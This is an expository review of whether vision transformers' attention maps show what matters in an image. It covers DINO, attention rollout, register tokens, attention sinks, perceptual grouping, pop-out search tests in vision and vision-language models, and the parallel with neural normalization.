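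*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a method for training a vision transformer without labels. The network processes crops of a photograph and learns to match the output that a slowly changing copy of itself produces from other crops. Each attention map in the paper shows the weights that the class token's query gives to the patches in the last layer, and leaves out the earlier layers and all the weights between patches. Each head gives its own map, and in some maps the bright area follows the outline of an object, although the training used no outlines.

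Caron and colleagues kept the patches with the largest weights, up to 60% of the total weight, and compared them with hand-drawn outlines. The overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 45.9% for DINO, 27.3% for the same type of network trained with labels, and 22.0% for a random baseline. These figures are for each model's best head, which a user could not identify without the outlines.

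Other researchers combine the heads. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024), a survey, describes averaging them. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the largest weight that each patch receives from any head. Suppose a patch of grass gets 0.04 from all six heads, and a bird's eye gets 0.12 from one head and almost nothing from the rest. Averaging gives 0.04 for the grass and about 0.02 for the eye, so the grass looks brighter on the map. Taking the largest weight makes the eye look three times as bright as the grass.

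A map from the last layer can also mislead because, by then, each patch's token contains information from the whole image. A large weight on the token is therefore not necessarily a large weight on what the patch originally showed. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Rollout averages the attention matrices of the heads in each layer, then averages the result with a matrix in which every token gives all its weight to itself. It includes this second matrix because the layer adds its mixture to the old token instead of replacing it. Finally, rollout multiplies the matrices of successive layers together.

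Suppose a network has two layers and two input patches, A and B. In the last layer, the class token gives all its weight to A, so an ordinary map shows A as bright and B as black. In the layer before, A gives all its weight to B. Rollout halves the weight at each step, so A and B each end up with 0.25, and the remaining 0.5 stays on the class token.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. They trained a small transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, this change had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the class token's weights in the last layer and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout's advantage almost disappeared in a larger model that classified the sentiment of sentences. For that model, they compared both methods with gradients,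 which estimate how sensitive the output is to each word, and found correlations of only 0.09 for the last-layer weights and 0.13 for rollout.

Rollout ignores the values, the final classifier, and the small network that follows attention in each layer. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it gives one map that isn't specific to either label. *GMAR* (2025) nevertheless says that rollout quantifies the influence of input tokens on the model's final prediction. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) is more careful and specifies that words such as "influence" refer to the rollout calculation, not to exactly what happens to the network's tokens.

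### Three meanings of "salient"

Dallain and colleagues ask whether DINO's attention can serve as "a single-pass, static saliency map" for a series of simulated eye movements. Their program reveals a small square of the image around the largest weight, then chooses further squares much as Koch and Ullman's network chooses places. A classifier then predicts the image's label from the squares revealed so far.

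Accuracy rose much faster with these squares than with random ones. It was also about 5% higher than when the researchers chose squares with either of two saliency models, GBVS, which uses local contrast, and UNISAL, a deep network trained on records of human gaze. In another test, they gave a convolutional network a single crop covering 2.1% of each image, and DINO's crops again produced the highest accuracy. The best case for reading attention weights as a map of what matters is that DINO's weights locate regions useful to other networks as well as to DINO.

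"Salient" can mean that a region stands out to people, that it affects the model's output, or that it receives a large attention weight. Researchers can test whether a region stands out by timing how quickly people find it, and whether it affects the output by altering it and running the model again. The weights are available without either experiment, which makes them a tempting substitute.

Dallain and colleagues' results link large attention weights to usefulness for classification, but not to standing out to people. UNISAL predicts human gaze better than DINO does, yet the regions it selected were less useful for classification. DINO may also have had an advantage because it was trained on ImageNet, the source of the test images.

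The link between attention weights and what matters in an image also depends on how the model was trained. *Teaching Matters*, by Walmer, Suri and colleagues, compared six vision transformers of the same size. In all six, each layer's best head matched the main object about as well by layers 3 to 6 as in any later layer. In the later layers of the two models trained with labels or captions, the weights became sparse patterns that repeated across heads and had no apparent relation to the scene. The models' internal descriptions of the image kept improving in those layers, so the sparse patterns did not mean that recognition had failed. All six models also had heads that gave most of their weight to a neighbouring patch in one fixed direction.

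### Large weights on small values

A heat map shows the weights but not the values they multiply. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.6 and a value of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a value of length 1. The first contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the mixture, and the second 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. On the map, the first token looks twice as bright, although it contributes only a fifth as much.

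*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured these contributions in BERT, a transformer for text, using 992 Wikipedia extracts. Each extract had two paragraphs, with a special marker after each. The markers received very large weights but contributed little, because the heads that gave them more weight tended to give them shorter values (the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69). This supports an earlier suggestion that a head with nothing useful to add puts its weight on the marker, because the weights must add up to one and the marker's value adds almost nothing.

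BERT also reduces the contribution of common words in a way that its attention weights do not show. Rarer words had longer value vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but a word's rarity barely correlated with its weight (0.06). These measurements come from text, but a vision transformer multiplies weights by values in the same way.

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales makes the map more accurate, but the map still does not show how a token affects the output. Two large contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel out, and later layers may not use what an earlier layer added.

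### Background patches and first tokens

In many vision transformers, some of the largest attention weights fall on empty background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced these weights to a small group of unusual tokens. In DINOv2, the successor to DINO, about 2% of the patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. They occurred mostly where a patch looked almost the same as its neighbours, as in a plain wall or a clear sky. The unusual tokens appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, about a third of the way through training.

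The researchers then tested what these tokens contained by training simple classifiers on single tokens. A classifier identified the patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, compared with 22.8% from an unusually long one. But the long tokens contained much more information about the image as a whole. When the task was to recognise car models, a classifier given one long token was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 10.8% for one ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network learns to find patches with little information of their own and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

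A patch of sky that is bright on the heat map can therefore be misleading even if its token has a large effect on the output. The effect comes from what the network has stored in that token, not from anything visible in that part of the sky.

Darcet and colleagues solved this by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, which do not belong to any patch. In models trained with registers, the long patch tokens disappeared and the attention maps became smoother. With registers in DINOv2, a method for finding objects without labels succeeded on 55.4% of images, up from 35.3%. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, rising from 84.3% to 84.8%, so two models can classify images almost equally well and have very different maps. The original DINO did not have the problem, which helps to explain why its maps looked so convincing.

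Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found out how the long tokens arise. In one model, fewer than ten units in the small network of the sixth layer were consistently very active at the affected patches, and the class token's large weights on those patches appeared immediately afterwards. By changing the activity of a few such units, the researchers could move the bright spots to any patches they chose, even into the shape of a heart, without changing the photograph.

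They could also move the stored information into an extra token outside the image, without retraining the model, and accuracy stayed the same. When they switched the units off instead, accuracy fell by about 20%. The network needs somewhere to keep this information, but that can be outside the image patches. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, includes four registers as standard and reports clearer attention maps, which it attributes partly to the registers and partly to a different way of representing position.

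Language models have a similar pattern, which *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) calls an attention sink. In most layers, the first few tokens of a text receive large weights regardless of their meaning. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which makes the weights sum to one. Even when no earlier token matches the query well, the model must still assign that weight to some tokens, and the first ones are convenient because all later tokens can attend to them.

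Researchers tested whether the meaning of the first tokens matters, using a model that could process only about a thousand tokens at a time. They measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. When the model lost access to the first four tokens of a book, its perplexity rose to 5,158. It was 5.40 when those tokens were kept and 5.60 when four line breaks replaced them. The model therefore depended on having tokens at the start, but hardly at all on their meaning.

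### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers who study language models had already argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks with attention on tasks such as classifying reviews. The weights generally correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. Jain and Wallace also kept the rest of each trained network fixed and often found very different weights that gave almost the same output. They argued that if a network would reach the same answer with its weight on other words, the original weights do not explain that answer.

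Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no trained model had produced the substituted weights. They first replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On some tasks this made little difference to accuracy, so those tasks could not show whether attention explains anything. They then trained complete models to make similar predictions with different weights, which proved harder than changing the weights afterwards. Finally, they used the weights from each model to guide a simpler network that processed each word separately. This network performed better with the ordinary weights than with the alternative ones, which suggests that the ordinary weights contained information about which words were useful.

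These results are compatible. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights can be informative, but not that they give the only or the complete reason for an output. Both papers studied networks with a single set of attention weights, so their results do not transfer directly to a transformer, which has many sets.

Researchers still disagree about how much the weights explain. *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025) cites many studies as showing that vision transformers' attention maps offer insight into how the models make decisions. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues more narrowly that rollout is closer to the network's computation than gradient-based methods are, because it uses the weights that carry information from the patches to the class token. That is a good reason to treat the weights as a record of where information could travel,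 but it doesn't establish which information changed the answer.

Researchers have to intervene to find that out. *AtMan* (2023) introduced a method that changes the attention given to each part of the input and measures the effect on the output. The method reached a precision of 65.5 on a test of locating objects in photographs, compared with 43.6 for rollout. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema designed for a different type of transformer from the text-generating model used in the test.

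### Object information outside the class-token map

Even the original DINO's attention maps can miss parts of objects or highlight the background. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the class token, which DINO trains to summarise the whole image, including texture and context. This dilutes the information about objects in the relations between patches.

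The Object-DINO method ignores the class token. For each head, it measures how similar the patches' queries are to one another, does the same for the keys and the values, and averages the three results. It then sorts the heads from all layers into five groups and keeps the group with the most heads from the last layer. In a test on 4,000 photographs, this group usually left out 4 of the 12 heads in the last layer and included many from the three layers before. A map that averages all the heads in the last layer therefore includes some that do not separate objects from the background, and leaves out earlier ones that do.

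Rawlekar and colleagues added their method to TokenCut, an existing technique for finding objects without labels, and measured how often the predicted box overlapped sufficiently with the real object. On one collection of photographs, using DINOv3, a later model in the series, the rate was 26.0% with TokenCut alone, 27.5% with better heads chosen from the last layer, and 30.8% when heads from earlier layers were also included. This is good evidence that information about objects is spread over several layers. It is weaker evidence that the class token dilutes this information, because TokenCut already compared the patches' keys and did not use the class token.

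Object-DINO's maps don't show attention weights either. Attention compares queries with keys, whereas Object-DINO compares queries with queries, keys with keys and values with values. Rawlekar and colleagues inverted the brightness of these maps in their illustrations to make the objects look bright instead of dark.

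## Grouping similar items and finding the odd one out

In *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos used displays of simple shapes to test whether attention groups similar items and whether it picks out an item that differs from the rest.

These two effects can work against each other. In the display of eight green bars and one red bar, a rule that favoured matching colours gave the red bar less attention than any green one. A network whose attention mainly groups similar items may be bad at detecting the odd one out.

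### Self-attention as relaxation labelling

Mehrani and Tsotsos expected grouping because self-attention resembles relaxation labelling, an older method in computer vision. That method starts with an uncertain interpretation of each place in an image. A faint mark, for example, might be part of a line or a speck of dirt. The program checks how compatible each interpretation is with those of neighbouring places. If the marks on either side are probably parts of a line, "line" becomes more likely for the faint mark too. The program repeats this until the interpretations are consistent. In 1978, Zucker described one form of it as "Gestalt-like similarity grouping", after the Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people see separate parts as a whole.

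In a vision transformer, the token's vector corresponds to the interpretation, and the dot product measures compatibility. The update then shifts each token towards compatible ones. In the nine-bar display, for example, it made the red token partly green. Mehrani and Tsotsos conclude that each layer performs one round of relaxation labelling, with the whole image as the neighbourhood in the standard design.

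Zucker distinguished horizontal processes, which connect different places at one level of description, from vertical ones, which connect different levels at one place. Both contribute to grouping, but self-attention is only horizontal. Mehrani and Tsotsos therefore regard it as a narrow, similarity-based kind of grouping, and suspect that vision transformers have trouble grouping by other principles, such as symmetry and proximity.

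The argument holds only if the learned matrices give high scores to similar tokens, which the attention formula does not guarantee. Each layer also has its own matrices, so a twelve-layer model does not repeat one fixed process twelve times. Only measurements on trained networks can show whether grouping happens.

### Measuring whether attention separates two groups

Mehrani and Tsotsos tested 11 trained models from five families, with 5 million to 86 million parameters. Each display had four rows of shapes, alternating between two groups that differed in hue, saturation, lightness, shape, orientation or size. They made 100 displays for each feature in each of three versions, 1,800 in all. In one version every shape fitted inside a single patch, and in the other two the shapes were larger.

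The researchers recorded the output of each attention layer, which is the mixture of values before the network adds it to the old tokens. They chose this over the attention weights because the output affects later processing, whereas the usual heat map shows only the weights for one chosen query. In ViT-Base, the output has 768 numbers, or channels, for every patch. The researchers left out the class token, treated each channel as a separate map of the image, and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1.

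For each channel, they averaged the output over the shapes in each group, which gave two numbers, A₁ and A₂, and calculated a grouping index:

GI = |A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂)

If the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, the index is 0.2. It is 0 when the channel responds equally to both groups and 1 when it responds to only one.

In ViT-Base, the mean index was above 0.2 in every layer for every feature. For hue, it exceeded 0.6 in the first layer. A channel scores 0.6 when it responds four times as strongly to one group as to the other. The other models also scored clearly above zero, except in the first layer of four models and the last layer of two. The size of the shapes made little difference in the one model for which Mehrani and Tsotsos report all three versions.

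Mehrani and Tsotsos also divided the average for the stronger group by the average for the background. In ViT-Base this ratio stayed above 1 but fell steeply from the first layer to the last, so in later layers the outputs for shapes and for empty background were similar. They interpret this as the network grouping background with figures, the opposite of what they would expect from attention.

The grouping index shows that the output distinguishes the two groups, but not that similar shapes attended to each other. Suppose half the shapes are red, half are green, and one channel represents redness. If shapes attend mainly to their own colour, the output might average 0.9 at the red shapes and 0.1 at the green ones, for an index of 0.8. If they attend mainly to the other colour, the two averages swap and the index is still 0.8. The researchers also compared the index with zero, but an untrained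 network would have been a more informative baseline, since random matrices could produce some difference between red and green shapes.

### Which patches attend to each other

Pan and colleagues examined the attention weights of 16 vision transformers to find out whether similar patches attend to each other. They used 2,001 photographs from O3, a collection that Kotseruba and colleagues published in 2019. Each photograph shows several objects of one kind, including one that differs from the others in colour, texture, shape or another visible feature. Pan and colleagues chose one patch on the odd object and one on an ordinary object. For every head in each model, they measured how much of each patch's attention went to the odd object, to the ordinary objects and to the background.

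In most models, patches in the early layers gave most of their attention weight to patches of the same kind. In deeper layers, the share given to the other kind and to the background gradually increased. Pan and colleagues call this contextualisation, since a patch can gain useful information from patches unlike itself.

The trend is harder to interpret because the distance between patches and the size of the background also affect the measurement. Neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object, so an early head that attends to nearby patches will appear to select for the same object. A head that spreads its weight evenly will appear to select for the background if the background fills most of the picture. But Pan and colleagues found the same trend in the learned matrices, which do not depend on the layout of any one picture.

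The trend also depends on training. SimMIM, a model that learns to predict hidden parts of an image, gave more weight to the same kind of object in its later layers, but stopped doing so after further training to classify images. Several other models, including those trained with DINO, also shifted back towards similarity in their last few layers, judging by their matrices. Pan and colleagues suggest that filling in hidden patches requires neighbouring tokens to be consistent, whereas classification benefits from combining different parts of a scene.

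Grouping by similarity is therefore a reasonable description of many early layers, but not of self-attention in general.

### Judging whether two dots are on the same object

The parts of an object often look different, as a person's face and jacket do, so grouping by colour or shape is not enough to identify whole objects. In *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023) tested how people group parts of everyday photographs. Seventy-two students kept their eyes on a dot at the centre of the screen while a second dot appeared about 3 or 6 degrees away. A photograph then appeared behind the dots, and the students reported as quickly as they could whether both dots were on the same object. The experiment used 255 photographs, each with four placements of the second dot, for 1,020 different trials.

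The students were right 90% of the time. They responded faster when the dots were on the same object, and fastest when they were also close together. When the dots were on different objects, the distance between them had little effect. This pattern fits the idea that attention starts at the central dot and spreads through the object, reaching nearby points sooner.

Adeli and colleagues built a model of this spreading from the features of trained vision transformers. It starts at the central patch and repeatedly adds adjoining patches that are similar enough to the region it already covers. It predicts reaction time from the number of steps needed to reach the second dot. The best version's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with people's reaction times, though models built on convolutional networks reached no more than 0.12. The transformer-based model also wrongly predicted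 that the distance between the dots would matter when they were on different objects.

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, took a more direct approach to the same task. They trained a small network to decide whether the two patches under the dots belonged to one object, using the patches' final-layer features. They trained it on about 30,000 pairs of dots on other photographs. Guessing would be right about half the time.

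| Network | Training | Correct same-object judgements |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 transformer | Self-supervised, large dataset | 91.9% |
| DINOv2 transformer | Self-supervised, large dataset | 89.0% |
| DINOv3 convolutional network | Learned to imitate a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% |
| Masked autoencoder (transformer) | Self-supervised, fills in hidden patches | 80.7% |
| DINO transformer | Self-supervised | 76.5% |
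| Transformer | Supervised, large dataset | 72.2% |
| Transformer | Supervised | 70.6% |
| Convolutional network | Supervised, large dataset | 67.4% |
| Convolutional network | Supervised | 60.0% |

DINOv3 was slightly more accurate than the students, who had to answer quickly and without moving their eyes. The original DINO was only about 6 points better than a transformer trained with labels on a dataset of similar size, so much of DINOv3's lead comes from more data and later changes to the method.

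These scores measure what the tokens contain at the end of the network, not the attention weights. The convolutional network in the third row has no self-attention, yet it did better than the original DINO transformer. A network can therefore learn to represent objects as wholes without self-attention, and good grouping in a transformer's features is not by itself evidence that its attention weights produced it.

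The similarity between patches seems to matter. Adeli and colleagues trained four supervised networks to reproduce DINOv3's pattern of similarities between patches while they continued to classify images. The networks' accuracy on the dot task rose by about 8 to 18 points, and they predicted people's reaction times better. The transformers gained more than the convolutional networks. The researchers also trained a small network to predict reaction times from DINOv3's features, and it reproduced the advantage for dots on the same object and the effect of distance within an object. But because it learned from the reaction times, its success doesn't show that the transformer groups objects by the same gradual process as people.

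### Finding the odd one out

For their second experiment, Mehrani and Tsotsos used the O3 photographs and P3, another set by Kotseruba and colleagues. P3 has 2,514 artificial displays, each with 49 items in a 7 by 7 grid. One item in each display, the singleton, differs from the rest in colour, orientation or size.

The researchers averaged each layer's attention output over all its channels and used the result as a saliency map. A program selected the highest point on the map, covered that spot if it was not the singleton, and moved to the next highest. The researchers counted how often it found the singleton within 15, 25, 50 and 100 simulated fixations. For ViT-Base, choosing points at random would succeed in 6%, 10%, 20% and 40% of displays, respectively.

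This test is generous, because a program that checked the 49 items one by one in random order would need 25 fixations on average and never more than 49. Random fixations find the odd one out only 40% of the time after 100 fixations because many land on empty background.

Even so, the attention maps of most models did no better than chance in the last layer. In ViT-Base, the maps highlighted colour singletons more often than other kinds, and early layers did best, but most layers scored below chance. The researchers also made maps from the tokens after the network had added the attention output to them. These maps generally beat chance and performed about as well as saliency models based on convolutional networks. The tokens therefore held some information about which item was different, even though the attention output did not highlight that item.

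On the O3 photographs, Mehrani and Tsotsos divided the highest value on the odd object by the highest value on the ordinary ones. A ratio above 1 means the odd object stands out more. The ratio was below 1 in every layer of every model, except the later layers of two models from the BEiT family. In most models, the highest value on the background was also greater than the highest value on the odd object.

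Saliency models have trouble with these photographs too. The best results that Kotseruba and colleagues had reported were 1.4 for the odd object against the ordinary ones, a success, and 1.52 for the background against the odd object, a failure. They also found that saliency models based on convolutional networks were worse than people at finding singletons, and that training on such images did not help. So these tests show that attention output is a poor saliency map, worse than those from models designed for the purpose, but they don't show that only transformers miss what people notice.

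### Why another study found pop-out

Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2024), in *Emergence of Human-Like Attention in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, reached the opposite conclusion with networks they trained with DINO. They sorted 144 attention heads into three groups by how similar their maps were on video frames. One group concentrated on faces, another on whole bodies and the third on the background. The researchers then showed the networks five artificial displays and averaged the maps within each group.

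The face group highlighted the item with the odd colour, size, shape or orientation. It also highlighted a square that differed from its surroundings only in the direction of its hatching, which the saliency model GBVS missed. The body group behaved similarly, and even the background group responded to odd colours, sizes, shapes and orientations. Yamamoto and colleagues argue that Mehrani and Tsotsos found no pop-out because their networks were trained with labels.

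That may be part of the explanation, but the two studies also measured different things. Yamamoto and colleagues mapped the weights that the class token gives to each patch. Mehrani and Tsotsos removed the class token and mapped the mixtures that the patches receive. These measures can give different results for the same network. Suppose every query in the nine-bar display, including the class token's, gives the red bar a weight of 0.480 and each green bar 0.065. A map of the class token's weights highlights the red bar, but a map of the mixtures is flat because every bar receives the same one.

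Averaging over channels can also hide a singleton. When matching colours attract attention, the red bar receives a mixture that is 48% red, while each green bar receives one that is only 2% red. A channel for redness would therefore mark the red bar clearly, and a channel for greenness would have a value of 52% at the red bar and 98% at the others. The average of the two channels is 50% at every bar, so the red one no longer stands out. The hundreds of channels in a real network may not cancel exactly, and ViT-Base did find colour singletons more often than the others. Still, a channel or head may respond to the singleton even when the averaged map scores poorly.

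The studies also looked at different parts of the networks. Mehrani and Tsotsos examined every layer and combined all the heads. A few heads that highlight odd items could easily have little effect on an average over a whole layer. Yamamoto and colleagues used heads from two layers of an 8-layer design and two layers of a 12-layer design. They chose these heads because their attention was closest to human gaze, not because they responded to singletons, so the result is not circular.

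Mehrani and Tsotsos's results suggest that training matters. The BEiT models, the only ones with a ratio above 1 on the photographs, begin with self-supervised training in which they predict hidden patches. The same BEiT design also produced very different maps depending on how it was trained. Because BEiT's training is partly self-supervised, it is slightly inaccurate to say that the earlier study used only supervised networks.

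Yamamoto and colleagues show five displays, one for each kind of singleton, and do not report how often the heads succeed, whereas Mehrani and Tsotsos tested thousands of images. The five displays show that some heads can highlight a singleton, but not that they do so reliably. To separate the effects of training and measurement, researchers would have to run DINO and supervised networks on all the P3 displays and score both the class token's weights and the attention outputs.

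### Visual search in vision-language models

Vision-language models can answer questions about a display, so researchers can give them the same search tasks they give people. Most of these tests measure only the behaviour of the whole system, not its attention weights.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether a target was present among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was the only green circle among red ones, the models were always right, however many objects there were. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially with more. People show a similar contrast, usually in their reaction times, but their accuracy also drops in this way when they have to answer too quickly to check the items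 one by one.

The researchers attribute the errors to the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping each object's features together when the same units represent many objects at once. A model can then report a green L that isn't there, the kind of error that Treisman and Gelade expected from people who are not attending. A counting test supports this explanation. The models counted more accurately when the objects all had different colours and shapes than when they were identical, so the number of objects alone does not explain the counting errors.

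Later, *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that vision-language models use internal markers for an object's location to keep its features together, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and attributed its errors to interference in attention between objects that share features. If attention responds to similarity, such interference is expected, because a red L and a green T each partly match a query for a green L.

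A model can correctly answer "yes" to a question about a green circle just by detecting green somewhere in the image. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) instead asked models which quarter of the image contained the target. GPT-4o located a circle that was clearly larger than the rest 83% of the time, with no significant decline as the number of other circles rose to 49. When the difference in size was small, its accuracy averaged 43% and fell as more circles were added. It also located a digit with a unique colour just as well when there were more digits, up to 99 others, but got worse with more digits when it had to find a 2 among 5s of the same colour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a weaker version of this pattern, and Llama 3.2 did poorly throughout.

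The task with circles is closer to a test of salience than the others, because the target can be identified only by comparing it with the other circles. In most of these experiments the question names the target's colour or shape, so success shows that a model can find a feature it has been told to look for, but not that an odd item would attract its attention without being mentioned.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, gave the same displays to 1,250 people and three small Google models. The task was to decide whether a plain yellow square, or a cube in the three-dimensional version, was present among 4 to 256 items. When colour alone distinguished the target, the models made errors less than 5% of the time at every display size. For the harder combinations, errors reached 40–50% in large displays. Across the 18 types of display, the error rates of people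 and models agreed strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This may be because some displays are harder for any observer, however it works.

One difference suggests that the models were not searching as people do. In the first condition, the items around the target were yellow circles and blue squares. In the second, the researchers replaced some of these with blue circles. This made the search easier for people but harder for the models. People probably ignored everything blue, which in a display of 128 items left them 42 yellow circles to check instead of 64.

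People also took longer and made fewer errors when the target was absent. The models tended to favor one answer in difficult displays. In the condition without blue circles, they wrongly reported a target in more than half of the largest displays without one. In the most complex three-dimensional displays, they missed up to 79% of targets but were almost always right when there was no target. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) notes the same tendency to answer "no" in weaker models, which makes them look accurate on displays without a target.

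Some of the errors may come from lost detail. One of the three models, Gemma 3, reduces an image to 256 tokens, so the largest displays have as many items as the model has image tokens. Lost detail cannot explain all the errors, because the models did well in equally crowded displays when the target had a unique colour.

Newer models have largely overcome the drop in accuracy. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked five models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 items, GPT-4o and o4-mini scored 50% and 54%, close to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90%, or 98% when it could reason before answering, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also scored 98%. Every model scored 100% when the red T was the only red item.

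Since accuracy no longer separates the two kinds of search in the best models, Wick counted each model's reasoning tokens as a rough equivalent of reaction time. GPT-5.5 used about 5 more tokens for each extra item when it had to find a combination of features, and hardly any more when colour was enough. Blurring the letters slightly did not increase its token use, so the extra tokens did not come mainly from making out small shapes. Opus 4.8 adjusts how much it reasons and used very few tokens on any of these displays, so the measure is almost useless for that model.

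When people search for a combination, each extra item adds 25.7 milliseconds if the target is absent and 9.2 if it is present. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, using about 3 extra tokens per item when the target was absent and 5 when it was present. This reversal seems to depend on the display, though Wick treats it as a major difference from people. In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-5.5 searched for a black T among black Ls and followed the human pattern, with each item adding 12.5 tokens when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present.

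The models differed most clearly from human pop-out on displays of tilted and vertical bars. People easily find a tilted bar among vertical ones but have more difficulty finding a vertical bar among tilted ones. The models had most difficulty confirming that a set of vertical bars contained no tilted one. Opus 4.8 was right on only 51 of 100 such displays, compared with 96 of 100 when it had to rule out a vertical bar among tilted ones. GPT-5.5 made no errors on either kind of display, but it typically used 241 tokens on the first and 69 on the second. The question used the word "tilted" in one case and "vertical" in the other, and Wick acknowledges that the wording may account for part of the difference.

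## Gain, feedback and limited capacity in brains and transformers

Two systems can behave alike in a search task for different reasons, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a transformer's attention works like a person's. Neuroscientists have also measured how attention changes the firing of individual neurons, which makes it possible to compare the computations.

### What attention does to neurons

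When an animal attends to a place, neurons that respond to that place usually fire more. According to *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network* (Chapman and Denison, 2025), attention also shrinks the area a neuron responds to and reduces the random variation that neurons share. People detect faint patterns and see fine detail better at the attended place.

A neuron's receptive field is the region of the view to which it responds. Sundberg (2009) summarises experiments in which researchers placed two stimuli inside one receptive field, one that excited the neuron strongly when it appeared alone and one that excited it only weakly. When the animal attended elsewhere, the response to the pair was typically between the responses to each stimulus alone. When the animal attended to one of the two, the response moved towards the response to that stimulus alone, as if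 the other had partly faded from view.

In 1995, Robert Desimone and John Duncan explained findings like these with a theory called biased competition. Objects in view compete for the responses of the same neurons, and attention is the outcome of this competition. Salience can bias the competition towards one object, and so can a goal, such as looking for something red.

### Normalization and the softmax

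Reynolds and Heeger (2009) proposed a model that puts the competition into a formula. It uses normalization, in which the activity of a group of nearby neurons divides each neuron's input. As *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* recounts, researchers first proposed normalization to explain responses in the primary visual cortex of cats, then found evidence for it in higher visual areas of monkeys. In simplified form, the response R of a neuron is:

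R = AE / (pooled AE + σ)

- **E** is the drive, or how strongly the stimulus excites the neuron before normalization.
- **A** is the gain that attention applies to the drive. It is 1 without attention and higher with it.
- **Pooled AE** is the sum of A times E over the group of neurons, including the neuron itself.
- **σ** is a constant that determines how strong the drive must be before the response levels off.

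Suppose two stimuli each excite a different neuron with a drive of 10, both neurons are in the same pool, and σ is 1. Without attention, each neuron's response is 10/(10 + 10 + 1) = 0.476. If attention doubles the gain for the first stimulus, its neuron's response rises to 20/(20 + 10 + 1) = 0.645. The other neuron's response falls to 10/31 = 0.323, although its own drive has not changed.

If the first stimulus appears alone, its neuron's response is 10/11 = 0.909, and doubling the gain raises it only to 20/21 = 0.952. Attention therefore increases the response to a strong stimulus by about 5% when it appears alone and by about 35% when it has a competitor. Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, tested the idea that attention works only through normalization. Their model reproduced the stronger effect of attention when several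 stimuli share a receptive field and fitted recordings from individual neurons well.

The same arithmetic can produce the results Sundberg describes. Suppose a neuron receives a drive of 10 from one stimulus and 2 from another, while each stimulus adds 10 to the pool. The neuron's response is 0.91 to the first stimulus alone, 0.18 to the second alone, and 12/21 = 0.57 to the pair. Doubling the gain for the first stimulus raises the response to the pair to 22/31 = 0.71, and doubling it for the second lowers the response to 14/31 = 0.45. In both cases, attention moves the response to the pair towards the response to the attended stimulus alone.

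The softmax, which turns a transformer's scores into attention weights, also divides by a total: it divides each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding to a score multiplies its exponential, which has the same effect as multiplying a gain. For example, two equal scores give two weights of 1/2. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to one score doubles its exponential, so the weights become 2/3 and 1/3.

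| Calculation | First stimulus | Second stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization, equal gain | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Normalization, gain doubled for the first | 0.645 | 0.323 |
| Softmax, equal scores | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Softmax, ln 2 added to the first score | 0.667 | 0.333 |

If σ were zero, the two calculations would give the same numbers. The constant matters most when stimuli are faint. With drives of 0.1 instead of 10, each neuron's response is only 0.1/1.2 = 0.083, so the neurons can respond weakly to everything. Softmax weights, by contrast, add up to one even when no key matches the query well.

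The normalization model and the transformer use the results of the division differently. In the normalization model, 0.645 and 0.323 are the responses of two neurons. If one neuron represents a red bar and the other a green bar, attention makes the first signal stronger and the second weaker, but the signals remain separate. In a transformer, 2/3 and 1/3 are proportions in a mixture, so the updated token contains information about both colours.

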